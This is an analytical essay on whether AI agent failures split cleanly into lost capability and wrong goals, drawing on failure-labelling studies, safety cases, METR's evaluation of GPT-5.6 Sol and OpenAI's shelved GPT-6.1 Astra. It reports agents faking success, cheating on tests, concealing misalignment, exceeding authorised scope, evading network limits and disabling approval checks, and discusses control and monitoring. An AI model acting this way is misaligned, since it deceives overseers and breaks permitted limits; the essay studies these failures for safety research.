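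Faked success may be the clearest mixed failure in any of these studies. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence at some point in 26% of failed runs, or about 17% of all the runs they analysed. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the step where the run became unrecoverable, so the agent first failed at the task and then did something else competently. If it was then trying to appear finished, the failure combined lost competence with a wrong target. But it could also have fallen back on a habit of writing the kind of report that usually ends a task. Nobody altered the conditions of these runs to test which explanation is right.

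### How far to trust the labels

A high kappa means that people applied a set of labels consistently, but the labels may still group different kinds of failure together. In Cemri and colleagues' first round, three people labelled five runs and reached a kappa of 0.24. They then rewrote, split and merged the definitions until they agreed, and later reached 0.88. *Sentry* (2026) reports values between 0.82 and 0.89 for its three labels, but one of these covers both drifting from the user's objective and acting on an unsupported assumption. Two people can agree perfectly on that label without deciding whether the agent's target had changed.

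Agreement is lower when people have to find the failures themselves. In *MASIF* (2026), a language model first marked suspected failures in each run, and two people then independently checked 45 of the runs. Together they found 21 failures that the model had missed, but both people found only five of these. The missed and disputed cases often depended on evidence spread over a long stretch of the run. Goal drift leaves this kind of evidence, so counts like these probably understate it.

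Automatic counts also depend on whether the labeller is told what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read runs from the start and flag those that were already lost. Given only the task's name, it caught 3% of the runs that failed because the agent had ignored a requirement, and given the requirements as well, it caught 22%.

### What holds under either count

Partial competence is probably the most common type of failure in these samples. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 57.9% of failures began with what they call an epistemic error, meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Only 32.8% began with missing knowledge or ability, and the rest had outside causes. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and agent software, making up 44% to 80% of failures. Without neglected requirements,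 the most ambiguous type of epistemic error, the group still accounts for about 43% of all failures.

In one typical case, an agent running on GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository before building a website. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder and found out only when it tried to save its work to the repository. Its coding skills were intact and its target was right, but someone who saw only the finished folder might have concluded the agent meant to put the site there.

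Agents also rarely stop once a run can no longer succeed. In 82% of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the agent carried on without making real progress. Most often it ran checks that could no longer change the result (28% of failed runs) or kept repairing the wrong problem (24%). An agent repairing the wrong problem still has a target, so long and useless activity is a poor measure of how much behaviour is targetless.

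There is much less evidence on the other types. None of the three sets of labels covers agents that switch back and forth between targets, so the rate of dithering is unknown. Studies that label each run once can't detect failures that change from run to run, and the error-incoherence figures described earlier measure variation in errors without identifying its cause. The studies also did not sort tasks by how much they differed from the models' training, so the shares they report describe agent failures in general and may not hold off-distribution. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

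## Where risk categories and safety cases rely on the division

When researchers label failed runs, the label they give an ambiguous case changes a percentage in their results. Developers and governments use similar categories to decide which risks to study, which defences to build and whether to release a model. Several of their documents treat failures of competence and wrong goals separately.

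### Knowing harm and honest mistakes

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The team includes several people who worked on the definition of goal misgeneralization, as well as Mikulik, who wrote *2-D Robustness*. They sort risks into four areas. Misuse covers people who deliberately use a system to cause harm, and structural risks arise when many people, organisations or systems interact and none of them alone is at fault. The remaining areas are closer to the two kinds of failure:

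- **Misalignment:** the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". For example, it gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although it knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm but "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences". For example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

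This line depends on what the system knows, whereas the distinction between capability and goal misgeneralization depends on how skilled the system is and what it steers towards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that they use "a very expansive notion" of knowing. It covers biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, and cases where training has led a model to believe that a harmful action is good. A competent system with a wrong goal would therefore usually count as misaligned, even if it hid nothing.

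The plan treats misalignment and mistakes very differently. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has the right goals, then monitor and restrict it as they would an untrusted insider, in case the training failed. The team relies on ordinary safety engineering to prevent mistakes, and lists four remedies: improve the system's capabilities, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, use shields that verify its actions are safe, and release it in stages. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They acknowledge that this is partly because severe harm is a very high bar. The rest of their plan does not cover mistakes.

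Shah, Irpan and colleagues call their risk areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They expect many real scenarios to involve several areas, and suggest combining the remedies for each. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which combines misalignment with misuse. A mixed failure in the sense used here would combine misalignment with a mistake. Their definition of a mistake covers only a short sequence of outputs, and they leave goal drift for future work, so an agent that wanders off its task over thousands of steps does not fit neatly under either misalignment or mistakes.

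Official assessments of AI risk draw a similar line between reliability and loss of control. Reliability problems include invented facts, harmful medical answers and errors that one agent passes to another. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining it would require extreme sacrifices or be impossible. This would require systems that are capable enough to undermine human control, have a propensity to use their capabilities that way, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. An agent that loses track of long tasks has a reliability problem here, but the same fault also counts as evidence that it could not yet escape control.

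### Capability thresholds and tests of propensity

Leading AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which describe how they will keep the risks from their most advanced models acceptable. METR, a non-profit that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add protections. In its policy for misuse, Google DeepMind maps each threshold to a score on a set of tests, and a model that scores below that needs no special measures.

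OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer document covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national regulation that would also be "capability-based".

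Companies usually report what a model tends to do separately from what it can do. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists capability scores and then the result of a propensity test. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

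AISI's simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6 Astra completing out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as the other model. Both results can be correct, because a propensity is a rate in a particular kind of situation and the two tests used different situations. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the section on alignment to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of its tests it had built after training.

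### "It could not" and "it would not"

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gave an early classification of the arguments available for advanced AI, ordered by how powerful a system each could cover. The first two columns of the table give its four arguments, and the other columns list what each seems to need to work.

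| Argument | Claim | What must hold for skills | What must hold for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | "AI systems are not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting" | Tests found the system's full ability, and nothing in use adds to it | The system tried its best in the tests |
| Control | They are not capable of it "given control measures" | The system cannot get round the measures | Little, since the target may be hostile |
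| Trustworthiness | They "behave desirably despite being able to cause substantial harm" | The system does not cause harm by accident | The target is acceptable and stays the same from tests to use |
| Deference | "Credible AI advisors assert that the AI systems are safe" | The advisers can judge correctly | The advisers report honestly |

An inability argument is a claim that the system could not cause the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is a claim that it would not. An inability argument works only if the system's lack of skill is stable, and the argument may depend mostly on one missing skill. Suppose a harmful task needs five skills, and the system succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task in about 0.7% of attempts. If a user, a new tool or a little extra training raises the success rate on the fifth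 to 90%, it completes the task in 59% of attempts.

Inability arguments also depend partly on propensity. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested often measured fewer blocks than they needed to and did worse than their abilities allowed. A dangerous-capability test would underestimate such a model's abilities, whether the model stopped early out of habit or aimed to score low.

A trustworthiness argument depends on the AI system having a target that is stable across situations. If an agent does nothing unacceptable in 300 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 10,000 failures. Even this limit holds only if the test runs resemble the million tasks.

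*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely mostly on inability arguments, which have relatively well-established methods. As models cross dangerous capability thresholds, developers will instead have to argue that the models will not use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. The other three arguments had no established methods, nobody had stress-tested them in the real world, and the stakes will be higher by the time developers need them.

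OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the company could not argue that the model lacked the ability to hack. In *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the release, OpenAI made other arguments. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions more reliably, which concerns propensity. It had added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, which is a form of control. It also limited access to the most advanced hacking capabilities, at first to a group of testers. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believed that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

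### One behaviour and three capability estimates

In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it was hard to separate what the model can do from what it tends to do. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

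The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

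Its three estimates depend on how it treats these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption about the model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It could not have solved the task properly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Its honest attempts would have gone like its other runs |
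| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Finding a loophole is as good as solving the task |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. The arithmetic implies the assumptions in the last column, and METR does not endorse any of them. A cheating run is evidence that the model can find loopholes and does so unprompted, but it does not show whether the model could have done the task as intended, which is what the time horizon is supposed to measure.

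A small invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. A model attempts tasks of five lengths, ten times each:

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The log-odds of success fall roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The fitted line crosses 50% at about 8 hours if the seven cheating runs count as failures, 16 hours if the tester drops them, and 69 hours if they count as successes. Most of the cheating occurs on the longest tasks, so counting it as success flattens the line and moves the 50% crossing well beyond the longest task in the test.

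METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Dropping the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This inability argument rested on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

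METR concentrated on capability because it considers this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control by current models. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, which it took as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR would be more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A lower rate of cheating could therefore mean that a model has a better target or that it hides its cheating better.

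### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Three months later, OpenAI had to weigh a gain in one kind of performance against a loss in the other. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said the same about how the model described its work to users.

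Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, and it used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes a choice between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised behaviour.

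Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles. Eighty are ordinary difficulties, such as a program that crashes, and 20 are limits that someone set on purpose, such as a locked folder. If the agent cannot tell them apart and pushes on half the time, it gets past 40 difficulties and breaks 10 limits. Training that changes only its persistence, so that it pushes on 90% of the time, raises these numbers to 72 and 18. This one change makes the agent more reliable, as measured by finished work, but worsens its propensity, as measured by broken limits.

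As with the coding agent that deleted data despite a warning, the remedy depends on whether the agent fails to recognise the limits or recognises but ignores them. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra do not establish which happened. Its inaccurate accounts of its own actions are just as ambiguous, because a model that has lost track of what it did can give the same false report as one that is hiding something. OpenAI treated all of this as a safety and alignment issue. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

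OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In September, an agent in training had got around its network restrictions, though Mint notes that the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

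*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's assessment of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its results on those tests weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

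## Whether the division distorts judgements of risk

Companies that treat lost skill and wrong goals as separate problems rely on an argument that several writers have made in parts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every failure in an unfamiliar situation is mainly a loss of skill or mainly the pursuit of a wrong goal.
2. Lost skill causes accidents of limited size, and it becomes rarer as systems improve.
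3. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can do unlimited harm, and the danger grows with capability.
4. So sorting failures into the two kinds tells researchers where to put their effort.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* made most of this argument. The commenter wrote that capability failures seemed much more benign and might go away as systems grow, while alignment failures might get worse. Knowing the kind of failure would therefore show how important and neglected a line of research is.

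### Whether every failure is mainly one kind

The best defence of this premise is that a rough division is still useful if most cases fall clearly on one side or the other.

However, the same readers disagreed about how to categorise a simple case, in which an altered picture of a panda fooled an image classifier, although they agreed about what the classifier did. One considered it a pure failure of capability, because a classifier does not search for ways to achieve anything. Another asked why it was not equally a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". A third replied that, if it was not a capability problem, the fault lay in the training objective, which did not penalise relying on fragile clues.

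Using "mainly" also assumes that each fault's contribution can be measured. The harbour cart's faults had no fixed shares, because the credit for each repair depended on which one came first. The division can still work for failures that separate cleanly, but the hand-labelled studies leave it unclear how many do. Langosco and colleagues themselves call the split between agents and devices "somewhat restrictive" and mention that systems of several agents do not fit it naturally.

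### Accidents by powerful systems

According to Langosco and colleagues, the only risks from a loss of capability are accidents due to incompetence. Mikulik worried more about the competent failure because a capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. A broken system usually does nothing to stop people from switching it off.

But an accident can be large if the system controls something important. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, list misalignment and "pure malfunctions", which involve no misalignment, as two possible triggers for a loss of control. They argue that pure malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, because such failures are difficult to rule out in advance.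 They also expect companies to give more capable systems wider access and more important work.

Errors can also become harder to notice as they become rarer. Suppose an old model makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 reports, and reviewers catch 95 because the errors are obvious. A new model makes errors in 20 of every 1,000, but these look plausible and reviewers catch 10. The number of reports with errors has fallen by 80%, but the number that reach readers uncorrected has doubled from 5 to 10. The shift from loops to invented facts in stronger language models could have this effect, since readers spot a loop at once.

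A better model makes fewer errors on any given task, and developers can improve their checks, but neither improvement limits the total harm if people respond by handing over harder tasks with fewer checks. Switching a system off also does not undo what it has done. If a confused agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, the records are gone even though the agent never resisted anyone.

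### How much steadiness harm requires

Langosco and colleagues claim that an agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, citing a theorem from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In the theorem's model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the robot's goal mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another. If the robot pursues the same incomplete goal indefinitely, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level. The proof requires that at least one unmentioned feature can fall very low, and that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

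One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and because users' attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The ranking system's goal includes only A and B.

Suppose A and B start at 2, C and D start at about 6.8, and no feature can fall below zero. The total is 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement (A and B), the total rises to 20 when all four features equal 5. If the system continues until C and D are zero, A and B are each about 7.1 and the total is only 14.1. So pursuing the wrong goal helps for a while, but pursuing it for too long does harm.

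Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can change the goal or switch the robot off at regular intervals, in which case harm is no longer guaranteed. To guarantee a benefit, they have to assume that the robot does not waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. A wasteful robot could do enormous damage within any interval, however short. How long an agent must hold a goal to cause harm therefore depends on how much it can do before anyone reacts, and could be as little as a minute for an agent that can empty a bank account in that time.

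*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a newer argument that a small error in a goal can be serious. It considers an agent that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 but then delays the agent for 1,000 steps, so that pursuing it earns about 0.1 per step. If the agent's learned reward mistakenly gives 5 per step at the intermediate stage, the best policy under that reward is to stay there forever. The agent that collected keys instead of opening chests had a similar fault. But this argument also assumes that the agent maximises the mistaken reward steadily, which an agent whose failure is mixed might not do.

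Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum of goal-directedness from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature. Systems in between may reliably promote an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. She argues that how much goal-directedness a disaster requires is an empirical question. She also argues that long-term goals matter most, because someone who only wants to win their current chess game has no reason to gather resources.

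Her argument is strongest for harms that take a long time. Suppose an agent with a harmful goal keeps it through each hour with probability 0.95. It would complete a one-hour plan in 95% of attempts, but a 200-hour plan in only about one attempt in 28,500. If 100,000 copies of the agent independently attempted the longer plan, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 97%. But nearly all the others would abandon the plan partway, giving developers tens of thousands of chances to notice.

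Quick harms come without such warning. An agent that pursues a one-hour plan in one run out of twenty would start it about 50 times in 1,000 runs and usually finish it. GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks also did not require the model to have the same goal in every run. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* made the related point that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable.

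There is some evidence that the danger grows with capability. Hadshar reports a study in which researchers specified the reward badly and more capable agents diverged further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. Goal misgeneralization is a different fault, since it can occur with a correct reward. As of October 2023, she had found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization, and suggested that systems at the time might not be goal-directed enough to show it. AISI has since reported unsanctioned actions against real organisations, but its account does not establish that the agents had learned a wrong goal in training.

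### Dismissing a goal, or inventing one

An evaluator who must choose one of the two labels can dismiss a half-formed goal as a bug, or attribute a purpose to a system that has only malfunctioned. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a case where either mistake is easy to make. An agent with permission to fix a storage overflow runs a command that deletes a company's working database. Under the framework, the same command is capability misuse if the agent was still trying to free up space, and task drift if it had adopted destroying data as its objective.

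A tester could put a large folder of temporary files next to the database and run the task again. An agent that was only trying to free up space should often delete the temporary files instead. If it still deleted the database, the tester would have a reason to suspect that it had another target, though the agent might also have failed to notice the folder.

Some methods favour the explanation that a failure was only a bug. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X for transcripts of AI systems that seemed to pursue goals their users did not want or to hide what they were doing. They regard the boundary between a purpose and a malfunction as inherently blurred, and they score uncertain cases as ordinary error. This is a sensible way to avoid exaggerated counts, but it will miss goals that appear only briefly.

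*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, counts a failure only when the developer corrects the agent or objects in the conversation, so it misses failures that developers fix without comment. It also excludes work the agent started on its own, such as reorganising code nobody asked it to touch. The website assistant's unrequested rewriting of the documentation would therefore probably not appear in its figures.

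The opposite mistake is possible in *ConflictBench* (2026), which tests how AI systems act when their interests conflict with people's. A judge reads the agent's actions and written reasoning in each failed run and attributes the failure to either insufficient capability or poor value alignment. The judge should blame capability if the agent's motives consistently put protecting people first. But another rule seems to count any run as an alignment failure if the agent's last action directly caused the bad outcome. A robot that misread a label and opened the wrong valve could then be judged to have bad values. Developers who acted on that judgement might retrain the robot's values without fixing its vision.

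Attributing goals to AI systems too readily can also do wider harm. Stix and colleagues warn that unclear definitions of loss of control could encourage false alarms and eventually make people sceptical of the whole subject.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the evaluator will do with the label. Suppose an investigation costs £1,000 and would prevent a £50,000 loss if the system has a harmful goal. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a harmful goal is above 1,000/50,000, or 2%. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a failure is a bug should still investigate, even though "bug" is probably the right label. The rule used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues may therefore work well for counting incidents but poorly for deciding which ones to investigate.

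### Two ways to set priorities

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent handles 1,000 orders a month, and the developers have time to repair one of four failures. They label each failure as lost skill or a wrong goal and repair wrong goals first. All the figures here are invented.

| Failure | Two-way label | Times a month | Share staff miss | Cost of each missed case | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
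| Always books the same courier instead of the cheapest | Wrong goal | 1,000 | 100% | £2 | £2,000 |
| Repeats one search until time runs out | Lost skill | 50 | 2% | £500 | £500 |
| Reads 1.5 kg as 15 kg on smudged labels | Lost skill | 5 | 20% | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Switches off an approval check for an hour, then switches it back on | Lost skill | 10 | 30% | £10,000 | £30,000 |

The developers fix the choice of courier because it is the only failure with an obvious and steady goal. They call the last failure a loss of skill because it appeared in only 1% of orders and went away when they reran the task.

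A graded description would record that the agent's skills were intact during that hour, that all its actions helped it finish the order without interruption, and that this target appeared in one run out of 100. Combined with the cost and the share that staff miss, these facts put the approval check first, the misread labels second and the courier third.

A defender of the division could reasonably object that no sensible developer ranks failures by label alone, since the label could be one consideration among several. The defender could also argue that the courier habit might be a sign of something worse. If there were a 1% chance that it came from a general tendency to disregard instructions, and that tendency would cost £1 million a month in a more capable version, the expected cost would rise by £10,000 a month. The courier would then rank second, behind the approval check.

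The ranking depends on the estimates. If staff missed only 1% of the cases in which the agent switched off the check, the expected cost would fall to £1,000, below that of the courier. Developers can debate and test each of these numbers, which a label leaves out. One repair may also work under either explanation. Removing the agent's permission to switch off the check would prevent the failure whether the agent was trying to avoid interruptions or had confused two settings.

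### Alternatives to the two labels

One option is to keep the division as an idealisation, which is Mikulik's view. Google DeepMind's safety team treats its own categories in much the same way. This option takes the least work, because an evaluator needs only one label and can set difficult cases aside. It causes problems when someone counts the labels, as the hand-labelled studies of agents illustrate. An evaluator could reduce these problems by adding a third label for cases that fit neither kind and reporting what share of cases receive it.

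Evaluations should score competence and pursuit separately. *No More, No Less* (2026) does something similar for agents that work through a computer's command line. Its tasks contain cues that the agent should use and distractors that it should ignore, and each agent gets one score for capability and another, for alignment, that measures how well it keeps to the user's task. The two scores were only weakly related. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability score but a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's two scores were much closer.

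Most agents that followed a distractor, or planted instruction, still did what the user had asked and then did something extra. An evaluator with only two labels would have had to call such a run either a success or the pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that never notices a distractor also gets the same credit as one that notices it and declines to follow it, so the researchers had a language model read one run per agent and record whether the agent reasoned about each distractor and whether it acted on it.

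Separate scores require more testing, and they can still miss a target that changes partway through a run. Neither score measures goal-directedness in the sense used by Everitt and MacDermott and their colleagues. To measure that, an evaluator would first have to name the suspected goal. The two averages also don't show whether the same runs scored badly on both.

Failures can be classified by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop or notice. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt). They distinguish three degrees: deviations, which are relatively easy to contain; "bounded" losses, which are difficult and perhaps very costly to contain; and "strict" losses, such as human extinction. Because researchers understand the relevant capabilities and propensities poorly, Stix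 and colleagues focus their practical advice on where a company deploys a system, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* proposes five severity levels for warning signs. The level rises as a behaviour moves from controlled research to systems in use and then becomes widespread.

An evaluator can use either scheme without deciding whether a system had a goal, which helps with mixed failures. But the severity of an incident does not show what to repair. A brief, competent attempt to avoid oversight in a laboratory would rank low on the institute's scale, although developers might want to correct the behaviour before it spread. Detectability is also hard to estimate from records of failures that people noticed, as the study of coding sessions illustrates. To measure it, an evaluator would have to plant known errors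 and count how many reviewers catch.
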